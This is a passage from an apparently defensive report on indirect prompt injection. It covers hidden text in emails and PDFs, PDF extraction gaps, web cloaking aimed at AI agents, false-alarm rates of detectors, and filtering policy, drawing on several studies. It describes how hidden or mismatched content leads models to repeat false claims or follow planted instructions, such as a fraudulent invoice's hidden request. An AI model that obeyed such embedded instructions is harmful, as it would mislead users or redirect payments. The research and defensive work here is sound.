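If the rule keeps only the plain part, the clerk sees only 4417 and pays the real supplier. This works only because the fraudster put the false account in the other part, and a fraudster who knew the rule would swap the two accounts. The rule would also strip many newsletters of almost all their content.

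If the rewriter keeps the visible HTML, everyone sees account number 9062, which the filter can catch if the supplier's account is on file. If the supplier is new, the filter has no record to check against, and the rewriter has deleted the other account number, which was the only sign in the message that something was wrong.

The rewriter is the last program to have both account numbers, so it should compare them before it drops either. If they differ, it can hold the message or include both in the new version. It can't work out from the email which account belongs to the supplier, so someone has to call the supplier on a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

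## Can a filter know what the model will read?

A filter can check exactly what the model will read only if it has that text. An application that extracts the text itself can give the filter the same text it sends to the model. But many applications upload the whole PDF to an AI company's service, and the customer can't see how the company's software converts the file, so a filter that runs before the upload has to predict what the model will read.

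Liu and Ming tested how much that result varies. Their measurements suggest that a filter can't reliably predict it from the model's name, or even from an earlier test of the same service.

### Twenty-five gaps between page and text

Liu and Ming had a language model search a machine-readable index of the PDF standard for places where two programs could plausibly handle the same file differently. They built 532 groups of test files from its suggestions. Open-source PDF programs disagreed on 154 of those groups, including 72 where they extracted different text. Many of the 72 had the same cause, so Liu and Ming reduced them to 25 *extraction gaps*, which are distinct ways for a PDF's extracted text to differ from its drawn page. They don't claim the list is complete.

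| Family | Gaps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The page shows one text, but the file declares another for software to extract. The declaration can apply to a whole font, a passage or a single character. |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that a person can't see on the page, for example because it is transparent, lies off the page or sits under a later drawing. |
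| Reading order | 3 | Every word is visible, but the file stores the words in a different order from the one a person reads. |
| Font decoding | 8 | The font lacks some of the information that links its shapes to characters. Viewers still draw the page correctly, but extractors have to guess the characters and don't all guess alike. |

Only the second family adds text that the page hides, so a search for hidden text would miss the other 14 gaps.

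Liu and Ming ran a one-page test file for each gap through 16 PDF tools. Ten of the tools both draw pages and extract text, so Liu and Ming compared the text each one extracted with the page it drew. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, with nine, and PDFium, an open-source engine, had the most, with 22. Acrobat's count is slightly low because it failed to export text from several of the font-decoding files, and Liu and Ming counted those failures as errors instead of mismatches.

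The other six tools only produce text, often for AI applications. They output the wrong text for 10 to 20 gaps. One, OpenDataLoader, advertises filters against hidden prompts in PDFs. It removed three of the 11 kinds of hidden text.

A filter and a model service that use two different reputable PDF tools can easily get different text from the same file. *CrackedPDFs* similarly concludes from earlier research that PDFs have no single correct interpretation, and that the text a parser extracts may matter more for security than what the user sees, because it determines what enters the prompt.

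### Seven commercial services

Liu and Ming then tested whether the wrong text changed a model's answers. They built each gap into a realistic one-page document with a false claim or answer that appeared only in the extracted text. The documents contained no instructions to the model, and Liu and Ming asked only for a short summary or the answer to a question. Some gaps suited both tasks, which gave 36 combinations of gap and task. They ran each combination ten times on each of seven commercial services.

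For comparison, they removed the gap from each document, left the visible content unchanged and ran every combination five times on every service. None of these 1,260 control runs produced the false claim or answer, so it didn't come from the models themselves.

The table shows how many of the 25 gaps made each service repeat the false content at least once. Liu and Ming tested both the interface that developers use and the company's own web chat.

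| Model | Developer interface | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (Qwen-Long; Qwen 3.5 in web chat) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0, but 21 in a 120-page file |

Liu and Ming counted a gap after a single success in ten tries, but this lenient threshold made little difference. In the developer interfaces, 169 combinations of service, gap and task succeeded at least once, and 161 of them succeeded at least eight times out of ten. This suggests that a service usually converts the same kind of file in the same way, so a defender could test the service to learn how it converts files.

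The gaps depend more on the conversion software than on the model. Three Anthropic models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were exposed to the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's interface but only 17 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where three kinds of hidden text and one reading-order gap disappeared. Sonnet 4.6 still had 15 when Liu and Ming reached it through Amazon's cloud. A filter designed around OpenAI's interface would therefore be wrong for the same model on Azure, while one designed around Anthropic's might work on Amazon's cloud.

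Gemini's web chat is an even harder case, because much of its resistance disappeared in long files. At 120 pages, all the semantic overrides and hidden text got through, along with one of the three reading-order gaps and six of the eight font-decoding gaps. Liu and Ming changed only the amount of harmless filler before the altered page. To predict what the model would read, a filter's developers would need to know where between 80 and 120 pages the change happens, and Google could move that point at any time.

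A service can also give the model the same page in two forms. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude receives an image of each PDF page alongside the text extracted from it. A filter that checked that exact text would still not have checked the images. If the interface already worked this way when Liu and Ming tested it, the images didn't stop Sonnet 4.6 from repeating false content for 15 of the gaps.

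### Later tests

Liu and Ming made their main measurements in March 2026, and the companies have since replaced most of the models they tested. Before submitting the study, Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven companies. They describe the discussions as ongoing and don't treat the replies as confirmation of the problem.

In the paper's own results, GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18 gaps, three fewer than GPT-5.4, which is the clearest sign of a fix. The missing three were text placed off the page and two ways of shrinking text to almost nothing. The semantic overrides and font-decoding gaps remained. OpenAI may have added a check for text in impossible positions or sizes, but that wouldn't make the extracted text match the page in general.

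The closest later tests use Office files instead of PDFs. Liu and Ming both worked on *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), which used 210 Word, Excel and PowerPoint files built to cover 21 kinds of mismatch. Each file contained a false fact that Microsoft Office doesn't display in its normal editing view. Four developer interfaces repeated the false fact in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the service.

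Claude's reading of Office files should be the easiest case in that study for a filter that imitates the service. Anthropic publishes the names of the tools its Claude app uses for this, including pandoc, a document converter, for Word. Three Claude models again shared one pattern, this time with 16 of the 21 mismatches. But the researchers' copy of pandoc, version 3.10, extracted an off-page text box that Claude never reported. The older version 3.8.3 also missed the text box, so Claude was probably using an older version too.

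A conversion tool's output also depends on its settings. Pandoc, for example, keeps the address behind a link when it writes Markdown but drops it when it writes plain text. A filter would need the tool's name, version and settings, and would have to change whenever Anthropic changed any of the three.

A filter that imitates a model's file conversion may be unreliable even with perfect information. For three kinds of mismatch in Word files, GPT-5.5 repeated the false fact in only four to six of 100 trials through its developer interface. The researchers reran those cases and asked the model to return the document word for word. The false fact appeared in a small fraction of the copies, while the surrounding text stayed the same. This suggests that the conversion varied between runs. A filter that imitated the usual conversion would therefore miss the false fact in the few runs where it reached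 the model.

A filter that carefully imitates the AI system's text extractor might be right about most ordinary files. Liu and colleagues tested 11 services and web chats on eight kinds of mismatch in Word files, and eight of the 11 behaved exactly like at least one extractor configuration the researchers had tried. Sixteen popular open-source AI projects also relied on a small set of extractors by default. Such a filter would be useful for catching accidents, but much less useful against an attacker, who can look for files on which the imitation fails.

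Li's results from October 2026 are the most recent. The test used five kinds of misleading Office file, including the report with the false security certification. The files succeeded in 64% of 400 trials, and for each of the eight systems, at least one kind of file worked every time. Success rates again differed widely between products from the same company. They were 80% for Claude's chat assistant and 24% for Claude Code, and 100% for Google's Gemini and 22% for Antigravity, Google's coding agent.

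Coding agents are especially hard to predict because they choose their tools again in each run. GitHub's Copilot CLI misread the order of a slide in three of ten trials with the same file. Nobody can know beforehand which tool the agent will pick, so a filter has to wait for the tool's output.

Li also ran an experiment that shows why getting the exact text matters. Li gave the same extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. All three models gave the wrong answer in every trial when the extraction was misleading, and the right answer in every trial when the text came from a clean version of the document, so better models evidently don't make up for bad extraction. One model checked an inflated budget total against the individual items and accepted it, because the extractor had inflated the items too and they added up.

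### A second copy of a web page

A filter can download a web page itself, but its copy may differ from the one the agent receives, because a web server can send different content to different visitors.

Website owners have long deceived search engines by *cloaking*, which means sending one page to the search engine's crawler and another to people. Someone who clicks on the search result can see that the page doesn't match, but an AI agent's user often reads the agent's answer without opening the page.

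*A Whole New World* (2025) explains why agents are easy to recognise. Many use the same few automation tools, which leave traces that a page can detect, and some companies publish the identifying details of their agents. The paper warns that a malicious site could use these signs to show agents a page that human visitors never see.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how popular websites treat agents. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 sites, sometimes as an ordinary Chrome browser and sometimes under the name of an AI agent or another automated program. In the main test they changed only the declared name. When they used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 74% of sites sent the same page they sent to Chrome, 5% sent a different one and 21% refused.

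Pages also change for innocent reasons, such as new headlines and rotating advertisements. Chen and colleagues therefore requested each page three times as Chrome and counted only differences larger than the page's normal variation. Otherwise, they would have found a difference on 7.2% of sites between two Chrome visits a minute or two apart. Even on honest sites, a filter that downloads its own copy can therefore check different content from what the model reads.

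Most of the remaining differences had little to do with AI. Requests from an invented research bot also got altered pages on 2.9% of sites, and the rate for requests using AI names was at most 1.7 percentage points higher. After checking the suspicious passages by hand, Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's page. Three concerned technical documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to AI agents, but not in the page it sent to browsers and Google's search crawler.

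Four sites in 4,705 is reassuring about popular websites, but much less so about attackers, who would more likely use an obscure or new site to mislead an agent. The researchers also couldn't send requests from the AI companies' own network addresses, so they would have missed most pages that sites show only to agents with a verified address.

The refusals are a bigger practical problem for a filter. A company's filter might request a page under the name of Anthropic's fetcher but from the company's own address. In the study, 17.7% of sites refused such requests. When Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real fetcher request 180 of the refused pages, it received 77% of them. For those pages, the filter would get an error message while the assistant would get a page. A filter posing as a browser would probably get a page, but that page could lack the sponsored text that agents receive.

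Markdown versions that sites openly provide for agents, such as Cloudflare's, create the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that a browser requesting Markdown received different text on 6.2% of sites, not counting changes in format. Nineteen sites addressed AI systems in the Markdown version. Most of those passages only pointed to an index or explained that the version was for AI, but one company's told assistants how to describe the company. A filter that fetched the HTML would miss that passage.

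The application can avoid these problems by keeping the response the agent received and passing it to the filter. A second copy is still useful for comparison. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services also fetch each page as a browser and flag any text found only in the agent's copy. They also recommend signed requests, which would let any operator prove which agent it runs. Signatures should reduce refusals, but a site could still send two verified visitors different pages.

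### Proving that two parsers agree

Even if a company knows exactly which parser the model's service uses, it may be unable to prove that its filter's parser will interpret every possible file the same way. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that for many formats, no general method can prove this.

They treat a file format as a *language* in the mathematical sense, which is the set of all strings of bytes that count as valid. If $L(P)$ is the set of files that parser $P$ accepts, the first thing to establish about two parsers is whether

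$$L(P_1) = L(P_2).$$

Whether a program can always answer this depends on how complicated the format is. The simplest formats are *regular*, meaning a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check them. Network packets of fixed length are an example. A program can compare two such machines, with $m$ and $n$ states, by running them side by side. The pair can be in at most $m \times n$ combinations of states, so the program can check every combination that some input can reach. If the machines both accept or both reject in each of these, they agree on files of any length.

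Formats with nested structures, such as lists inside lists, need a parser with more memory. A general method still exists for *deterministic context-free* formats, where the parser never has to choose between ways of continuing. For more complicated classes of formats, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every pair of grammars.

Sassaman and colleagues recommend keeping any format below that boundary when security depends on two parsers agreeing. They consider JSON, a simple text format for exchanging data, close to the most complicated format that a designer should use, and HTML5 far beyond the boundary. They also criticise the old internet advice that programs should be liberal in what they accept, because it leads each program to repair bad input in its own way. The font-decoding gaps in PDFs fit this criticism, since viewers and extractors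 fill in the missing information differently.

This limit rules out a single method that works for every pair of parsers, but somebody might still prove that two particular parsers agree. Disagreement is easy to prove, because one file that the two parsers read differently is enough. Testing alone can't prove agreement in practice, even for small files, because a file of 1,024 bytes has $256^{1024}$ possible contents, which is more than $10^{2466}$.

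Even when a format is simple, two parsers can accept the same file and recover different content from it. Sassaman and colleagues give an example from the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. When a certificate listed several names, the OpenSSL software returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted it for two of the sites, and Firefox accepted it for any site. Similarly, if a JSON file gives the same field twice, one parser may keep the first value and another the last. A safe format therefore has to give every valid file exactly one meaning, and parsers have to reject invalid files.

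A filter usually only has to determine what the model will read from one particular file, which takes much less than a general proof. If it can run the service's parser with the same version and settings, it can check the output for that file. If it already has the finished text, it doesn't have to compare parsers.

### What would settle the question

An AI company could show its customers what the model reads by returning the exact text and images it gives the model for each file. It could also report the extractor, its version and its settings, so that customers would notice when any of these changed.

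The customer needs this record before the model acts on the file. The service could convert the file, return the result, and run the model on that same result once the customer's filter has approved it. Converting the file again for the second step might produce a different result, as apparently happened with GPT-5.5.

It is technically possible for a filter to know what the model will read, at least when the model runs on the customer's own computer. Liu and Ming tested two programs that run models this way, Ollama and LM Studio, and could directly inspect the model input, which is the text a filter would need. Running a model locally didn't make the extraction more faithful, however. They found false content in the input for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio.

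Asking a model to repeat the document is a poor substitute because the model may leave out or correct a passage, and the service may convert the file differently the next time. Liu and Ming's scanner for the 25 gaps can flag files that extractors may convert differently, but it doesn't show which text a particular service will use.

Liu and colleagues suggest testing services with a fixed set of documents until the services provide a record. If the answers change, the conversion has probably changed. A small set may be enough, since Liu and Ming made a four-page PDF from which each of their 16 tools extracted different text. But on a commercial service, the result would only suggest what kind of tool is in use. The tests would also have to cover every route and a range of file lengths.

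Customers could use the same documents to check a service's record. If a word planted in a test document appears in the model's answer but not in the record, the model received something that the service left out of the record.

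## Is a mismatch evidence of an attack?

A filter that follows the third position holds an item when its versions disagree. A filter that follows the second position ignores text outside the rendered view, but the company still has to decide whether to suspect a sender who hid text. Both decisions depend on how often harmless items contain mismatches and how rare hostile items are.

### Eight web pages in a million

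Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as www.example.com) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They checked the matches, partly by hand, and found that only 43% were injections. The rest included tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection. The confirmed injections appeared on about eight pages per million and on one host in 87,000.

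Two more sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. In January 2026 the researchers, where necessary, loaded the pages in a browser to check whether a visitor could see the text.

| Where the injection was | Number |
|---|---|
| In headers, comments, metadata or other data that browsers never draw | 10,779 |
| In a page element that the browser hid or obscured | 2,703 |
| In plain view | 236 |
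| No longer on the page | 1,583 |
| On a page that wouldn't load | 86 |

The top two rows make up 87.6% of all the injections, and 98.3% of those whose visibility the researchers could establish.

Much of this comes from HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before the page itself, which held 7,887 of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every match in a header as an injection because such phrases have no ordinary use there. That rule is reasonable, but it means that over half the collection was certain to count as hidden. Only a system that gives its model the server's raw response would read those injections.

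Many of the injections weren't attacks on the people whose assistants read them. The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of those in the main crawl. Across the whole collection, about 4,100 injections were meant to keep AI systems away from personal or copyrighted material. Another 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by instructing any AI that writes job applications to identify itself in the first line. About 1,500 promoted a product, a job candidate or a source, and only 13 were requests for secrets. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to spoil an AI's output, often with a request for random numbers. Some injections had more than one purpose.

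A site owner who tells crawlers not to copy a biography isn't trying to defraud anyone. An application should still keep its assistant from following that instruction, but there is little reason to refuse the whole page.

### How often hidden text is an injection

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help detect injections. Their survey can't show how much it would help, because they measured how often injections are hidden, not how often hidden text is an injection.

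By the survey's figures, about eight in a million web pages contain an injection, and about seven of those eight hide it. If only 1% of the other pages contained hidden text, a filter that flagged hidden text would flag about 10,000 harmless pages along with those seven. The true share is surely higher, because collapsed menus and screen-reader labels are very common. If it were half, only about one in 71,000 flagged pages would contain a hidden injection. The survey missed injections in unfamiliar wording, but even if there were ten times as many, almost every page the filter flagged would be harmless.

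Bayes' rule gives the general relation. Let $A$ mean that an item is hostile, $H$ that it is harmless, and $M$ that it contains a mismatch. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid M)}{P(H \mid M)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(M \mid A)}{P(M \mid H)}.$$

The left side is the odds that an item with a mismatch is hostile. It equals the odds before checking for a mismatch, multiplied by a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence. The survey gives a rough value for the ratio's numerator, $P(M \mid A)$, but none for its denominator, $P(M \mid H)$.

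A narrower definition of $M$ can make the evidence much stronger. Many harmless pages contain hidden text, but few contain hidden instructions to an AI.

### Soup recipes and a Sony settlement

Harmless and hostile mismatches in email can look almost the same. Cisco Talos describes a phishing email that was made to look like it came from the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield and contained a hidden line offering four soup recipes. Word to the Wise's *Mailbox preview and HTML content* (2015) describes an email from Sony about a legal settlement that contained a hidden warning that the reader would lose access to Litmus, an email-testing service, in two days. The Sony email seems to have been genuine. Somebody had probably reused a Litmus template and forgotten to change the hidden text.

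Both hidden lines were *preheaders*, short text that appears after the subject in the inbox but not in the opened message. Whether a preheader counts as hidden therefore depends on the view. A filter that rated the two lines by their wording might well rank Sony's as more suspicious, because it was urgent and had nothing to do with Sony.

Hidden text has many other innocent causes. Suped's *What does the SpamAssassin rule FONT_INVIS_MSGID test for?* (2025) lists alternative layouts for phones and desktops, formatting left over from copied text, and fields that software fills in when it sends the message. *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*, by the email security company Mimecast, adds footers and accessibility markup. The company reports that hidden text appears constantly in legitimate email and that flagging every instance would overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

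The plain-text and HTML parts of a legitimate email can also differ by accident. SpamAssassin warns about such differences, and according to *MPART_ALT_DIFF*, a help page from the newsletter service Buttondown, a very common reason for the warning is that one part is blank. In *AMP content causes MPART_ALT_DIFF_COUNT SPAM warning* (2022), a marketer reports that a similar warning disappeared after the email's AMP part, a third version with interactive features, was removed.

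Sometimes a filter reports a mismatch that doesn't exist. Buttondown's *HTML_FONT_LOW_CONTRAST* explains that SpamAssassin can miss a box's background colour and so treat visible white text in a black box as white on white.

None of these sources measures how often ordinary email contains hidden text. Researchers mostly studied mail that someone already suspected. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) looked for hidden content in malicious emails. *Email cloaking*, a set of notes on another study, reports 102,156 attacks using invisible HTML among 8.8 million emails, or 1.2%, but the emails came from spam collections. Talos's comparison of spam with legitimate mail used an unusual sample, and Barracuda counted only attacks.

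Talos found that hidden text is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail, which is consistent with Mimecast's report that it is common in legitimate mail. Suppose, with invented figures, that one email in ten is hostile, and that 60% of hostile emails and 20% of harmless ones contain hidden text. Finding hidden text then triples the odds that an email is hostile, from 1:9 to 1:3, but three out of four emails with hidden text are harmless.

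SpamAssassin treats invisible text as partial evidence of spam. According to Suped, its rule applies only if the message's identifier also has a certain form and the message lacks several signs of normal mail, such as a campaign number. The rule then adds about 2.5 points to the message's spam score, half of the default threshold, so invisible text isn't enough to mark a message as spam without other evidence.

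### A scanner tried on ordinary PDFs

The figures for PDFs are better. Liu and Ming used their scanner to check 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers on security and AI for the 25 extraction gaps. The scanner examines a file's structure and ignores its wording. It reports a *high-confidence* finding when the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap. Liu and Ming stress that such a finding doesn't mean the file is malicious.

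The table gives the share of files with each kind of finding.

| Kind of gap | Web PDFs, any finding | Web PDFs, high confidence | Papers, any finding | Papers, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 0% | 3.08% | 0% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

High-confidence hidden text is rare in both collections, appearing in 14 web PDFs (0.28%) and two papers (0.04%). Given chance alone, the true rate for web PDFs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.47%. Liu and Ming treated all the files as harmless but didn't report checking these 16 by hand, so one or two could have been real attacks.

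The rate of font findings depends heavily on where the files come from. Many academics write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that often embeds fonts without the translation table that extractors need. A filter that held every file with a high-confidence font finding would stop about one in 400 web PDFs but one in 15 academic papers.

Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the high-confidence font findings, chosen at random, and all were harmless. The sample is too small to rule out a few hostile files among the rest. Even if 9% were hostile, 30 random picks would all be harmless about one time in 17. But the sample shows that a missing font table is usually not a sign of an attack.

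Reading-order findings were common because columns and tables are common. The scanner never gave them high confidence.

The conference reviewers who accepted the study were concerned that the scanner's rigid rules can't be adjusted to trade missed attacks against false alarms. They also pointed out that a file with an extraction gap may still be safe to give to a model. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, not to block files.

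### If one PDF in 10,000 is hostile

Suppose that one PDF in 10,000 uses hidden text to attack an AI system, and that the scanner catches every such file. In Liu and Ming's web PDFs, the scanner flagged 0.28% of harmless files.

Among a million PDFs, 100 are then hostile, and the scanner flags all of them. It also flags 0.28% of the other 999,900, which is about 2,800 files. So only 3.4% of the roughly 2,900 flagged files are hostile.

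In symbols, let $b$ be the share of files that are hostile, $s$ the share of hostile files that the scanner catches, and $f$ the share of harmless files that it flags. The share of flagged files that are hostile is

$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}.$$

Nobody knows $b$ for a typical company, so the table uses several values. It keeps $s$ at 100% and uses three of the scanner's measured rates for $f$. The last column applies to a filter that acts on font findings in academic papers.

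| Hostile files | $f$ = 0.04% | $f$ = 0.28% | $f$ = 6.81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 26% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4% | 0.36% | 0.01% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.28%, most flagged files are hostile only if more than about one in 360 of all files checked is hostile. That might be true of an inbox during a targeted campaign, but probably not of PDFs that an assistant finds through web search. The share of hostile files also changes over time. Mimecast cites a Google finding that malicious injections on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A rise of that size in hostile PDFs would lift the 3.4% to only 4.5%.

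The assumption that the scanner catches everything is optimistic. It flagged all 25 of Liu and Ming's own test files, but only five of seven samples from another toolkit. It missed a prompt in the file's metadata and one that used zero-width characters, which it wasn't designed to find. If it caught five in seven hostile files generally, 2.5% of flagged files would be hostile instead of 3.4%. More seriously, 29 of the 100 attacks would get through.

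A flag that is right 3.4% of the time can justify holding a file for review, but it is a poor reason to block it. A company that receives 10,000 PDFs a day would have about 29 to review, one of them hostile. At $5 a review, it would spend $145 for each attack it finds, which is cheap if the attack could redirect a supplier's payment. At 10,000 academic papers a day, holding every paper with a font finding would mean about 680 reviews, nearly all pointless.

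Software can do part of the review. Liu and Ming's scanner took under 0.3 seconds per paper, while drawing the pages and running OCR took over 20 seconds. Scanning 10,000 files and running OCR on only the 29 flagged ones would take about an hour of computing, compared with more than two days to run OCR on all of them.

However, OCR can confirm only that the text is hidden. It would clear files that the scanner had misjudged, as it does in *PhantomLint*, but it would also confirm every leftover footer that really is invisible. A person or another program still has to read the hidden text and judge whether it matters.

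### Harmless files that resemble hostile ones

A detector can score very well in a test because the harmless files are too easy to recognise. If researchers plant hidden text in half their PDFs and leave the rest untouched, a detector may learn only to detect that a program has altered the file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian designed *CrackedPDFs* to prevent this. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and worksheets, then made both hostile copies, which contain hidden instructions, and matched harmless variants. The full collection has 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 are hostile.

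They tested the detectors on 2,919 files from documents that the detectors hadn't seen in training. A third of the files were hostile. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged files that are hostile, with *recall*, the share of hostile files that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

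A perfect detector scores 1. Flagging every file in this test would score 0.5, because precision would be one third and recall 1.

| Detector | What it examined | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier from Meta | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | File structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | Signs chosen in advance | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, a more flexible statistical model | File structure | 0.651 |
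| Combined detector | File structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000, but failed the audit |

The models given only structure did badly, and logistic regression was hardly better than flagging every file. This agrees with Liu and Ming's advice, since an odd structure is weak evidence of intent when harmless files can have it too. PromptGuard, which was given only the text, detected just a quarter of the hostile files.

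The perfect score was misleading. The program that made the hostile files had wrapped each hidden instruction in a fixed marker, and the audit found that the word-frequency model relied on such markers and other artificial phrases, which a real attacker wouldn't include. The combined detector worked from text without the markers. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian retrained it with randomly shuffled labels, its score fell to 0.500, which suggests that it had originally learned something real about the files.

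The combined detector caught 971 of the 973 hostile files and raised 78 false alarms, for a precision of 92.6%. It correctly classified 95.9% of the hostile files and their harmless matched variants, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the variants and almost none of the other harmless files.

The precision would be much lower in ordinary use. The detector raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files, a rate of 4%. If one file in 10,000 were hostile and the false-alarm rate stayed at 4%, only about 0.25% of flagged files would be hostile. Real PDFs may look more like the clean originals, on which the detector made almost no mistakes, but 973 originals are too few to measure a very low false-alarm rate.

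The detector scored every hostile file higher than its harmless version, so a stricter cut-off might help. But a filter in real use has to judge each file without a harmless version to compare it with.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested only artificial, one-page files made by known programs, and they acknowledge that the results don't cover scanned documents, arbitrary real-world PDFs, or attackers who adapt to the detector. In a further test on kinds of attack left out of the training, the detector did well on several but failed on instructions disguised as acrostics. It scored the hostile file above its twin only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

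### Block, hold or log

The detector that combined structure with text did best, and that combination is a sensible basis for policy. The company should check what the two versions contain and whether the difference would change what a person or an assistant does. A mismatch alone usually justifies no more than a note in the log, because mismatches are so common.

| Mismatch | Response | Reason |
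|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email or document that orders an AI to act or to conceal something | Block | Honest senders have almost no reason to include it |
| Hidden notice to AI systems on a web page | Remove the text, read the rest and log it | Many site owners use these against scrapers and bots |
| Two versions with different accounts, amounts, dates or contract terms | Hold | A mistake is possible, but acting on the wrong version could be expensive |
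| Hidden statement that bears on the task, such as a claim that finance approved a payment | Hold | It may be a leftover, but the reader can't check what they can't see |
| Two parsers that find different attachments | Hold | Bad software often causes this, but one attachment may have escaped scanning |
| Other hidden text, such as preheaders and footers | Log, and add a little to the spam score | It is common in legitimate email |
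| Blank plain-text part, missing font table or unusual reading order | Log, and extract the text another way if the task needs it | These are mostly faults in ordinary software |

These responses rest partly on judgement. For example, no study has measured how often legitimate invoices contain two different account numbers, though it must be very rare. A hidden instruction to an AI could also come from a security team testing its own company, so there needs to be a way to release even blocked items.

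Under these rules, the filter blocks the fraudulent invoice because of its hidden request to AI assistants. Without that request, the filter would hold the invoice because of the two account numbers.

A company can improve on these defaults by logging mismatches for a few weeks before it acts on any. The log will show how often its own suppliers and newsletters produce each kind, which the published studies of email don't report. A publisher that receives hundreds of LaTeX manuscripts will find that font faults aren't evidence of an attack. A payments team may find that none of its regular suppliers sends invoices with hidden text.

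## What is lost when content is flattened or redrawn?

Converting incoming mail to plain text gives every reader the same words, but it discards the markup that could show which words were hidden. If a company redraws the mail as images instead, the appearance survives and anything that isn't drawn, such as link addresses, is lost. The fourth position usually needs one of these conversions, and the second needs a drawn page for the model as well as the clerk. Either conversion could lose honest content or make a model easier to mislead.

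### One hundred injections in four versions

Khodayari and colleagues tested how the form of a page affects a model, using real injections from their web survey. They removed duplicates, picked one page for each distinct injection and chose 100 of these pages at random. They gave each page to 13 models in four versions (plain text, HTML, the raw server response and a snapshot of the rendered page) and asked only for a summary. They inspected the answers from all 5,200 runs by hand.

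| Version of the page | Model followed the injection | Run failed | Followed, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the markup. Most of the injections in the survey were hidden, and a model that receives HTML can use the markup to identify text in comments or in elements hidden by styling. Once the tags are stripped, that text looks like the rest of the page.

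The three smallest models were the easiest to mislead, following the injection in 8% of their plain-text runs. Even without them, models followed it more often in plain text than in the other versions. The published rates imply that the other ten models followed the injection in about 27 of their 1,000 plain-text runs and about four of their 3,000 runs on the other versions.

### Pages too long to finish

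HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and many were too long for a model to accept. A model that fails before it answers can't follow an injection, so these failures lower the measured rate of successful injections without making the model safer. Khodayari and colleagues warn against treating the low rates for HTML and raw responses as evidence that models resist injections in those formats.

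The failures probably don't explain the whole gap. Let $x$ be the share of the failed HTML runs in which the model would have followed the injection if it had finished. For HTML to do as badly as plain text,

$$0.011 + 0.203x = 0.039, \quad \text{so} \quad x \approx 0.14.$$

That is well above the 8% that the smallest models reached on plain text. The snapshots also failed at the same low rate as HTML.

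Length could still matter in the runs that finished, because an instruction may have less influence when thousands of words of markup surround it. The instruction's position could matter too. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of tests with long documents, an injection in a code review task succeeded 53% of the time at the front and 87% at the end. Stripping a page's tags shortens it and may also change how far an instruction is from the end.

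Khodayari and colleagues don't report checking that each injection was present in all four versions. A snapshot can leave out text that the browser has switched off, so some injections may not have reached the model. That could explain the low snapshot rate even if the snapshot's structure didn't help the model. Including instructions from server headers would have the opposite effect, because they would lower the plain-text rate and hide part of the gap.

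### Summaries and actions

Khodayari and colleagues measured whether an injection changed the summary, not whether it would have changed an agent's later actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses a stricter criterion for agents, counting an attack as successful only if the attacker's chosen text appears in the agent's call to a tool that takes an action.

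Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven agents on 1,024 tasks each in *BrowseSafe++*, making up to 64 attempts per task and revising the injection after each failure. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 41% of the tasks where the aim was only to change its answer, but on 8% of those where the aim was to change something in its workspace, such as a file or a message. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 81% and 29%. A summarisation test could therefore exaggerate the risk that an agent will take a harmful action.

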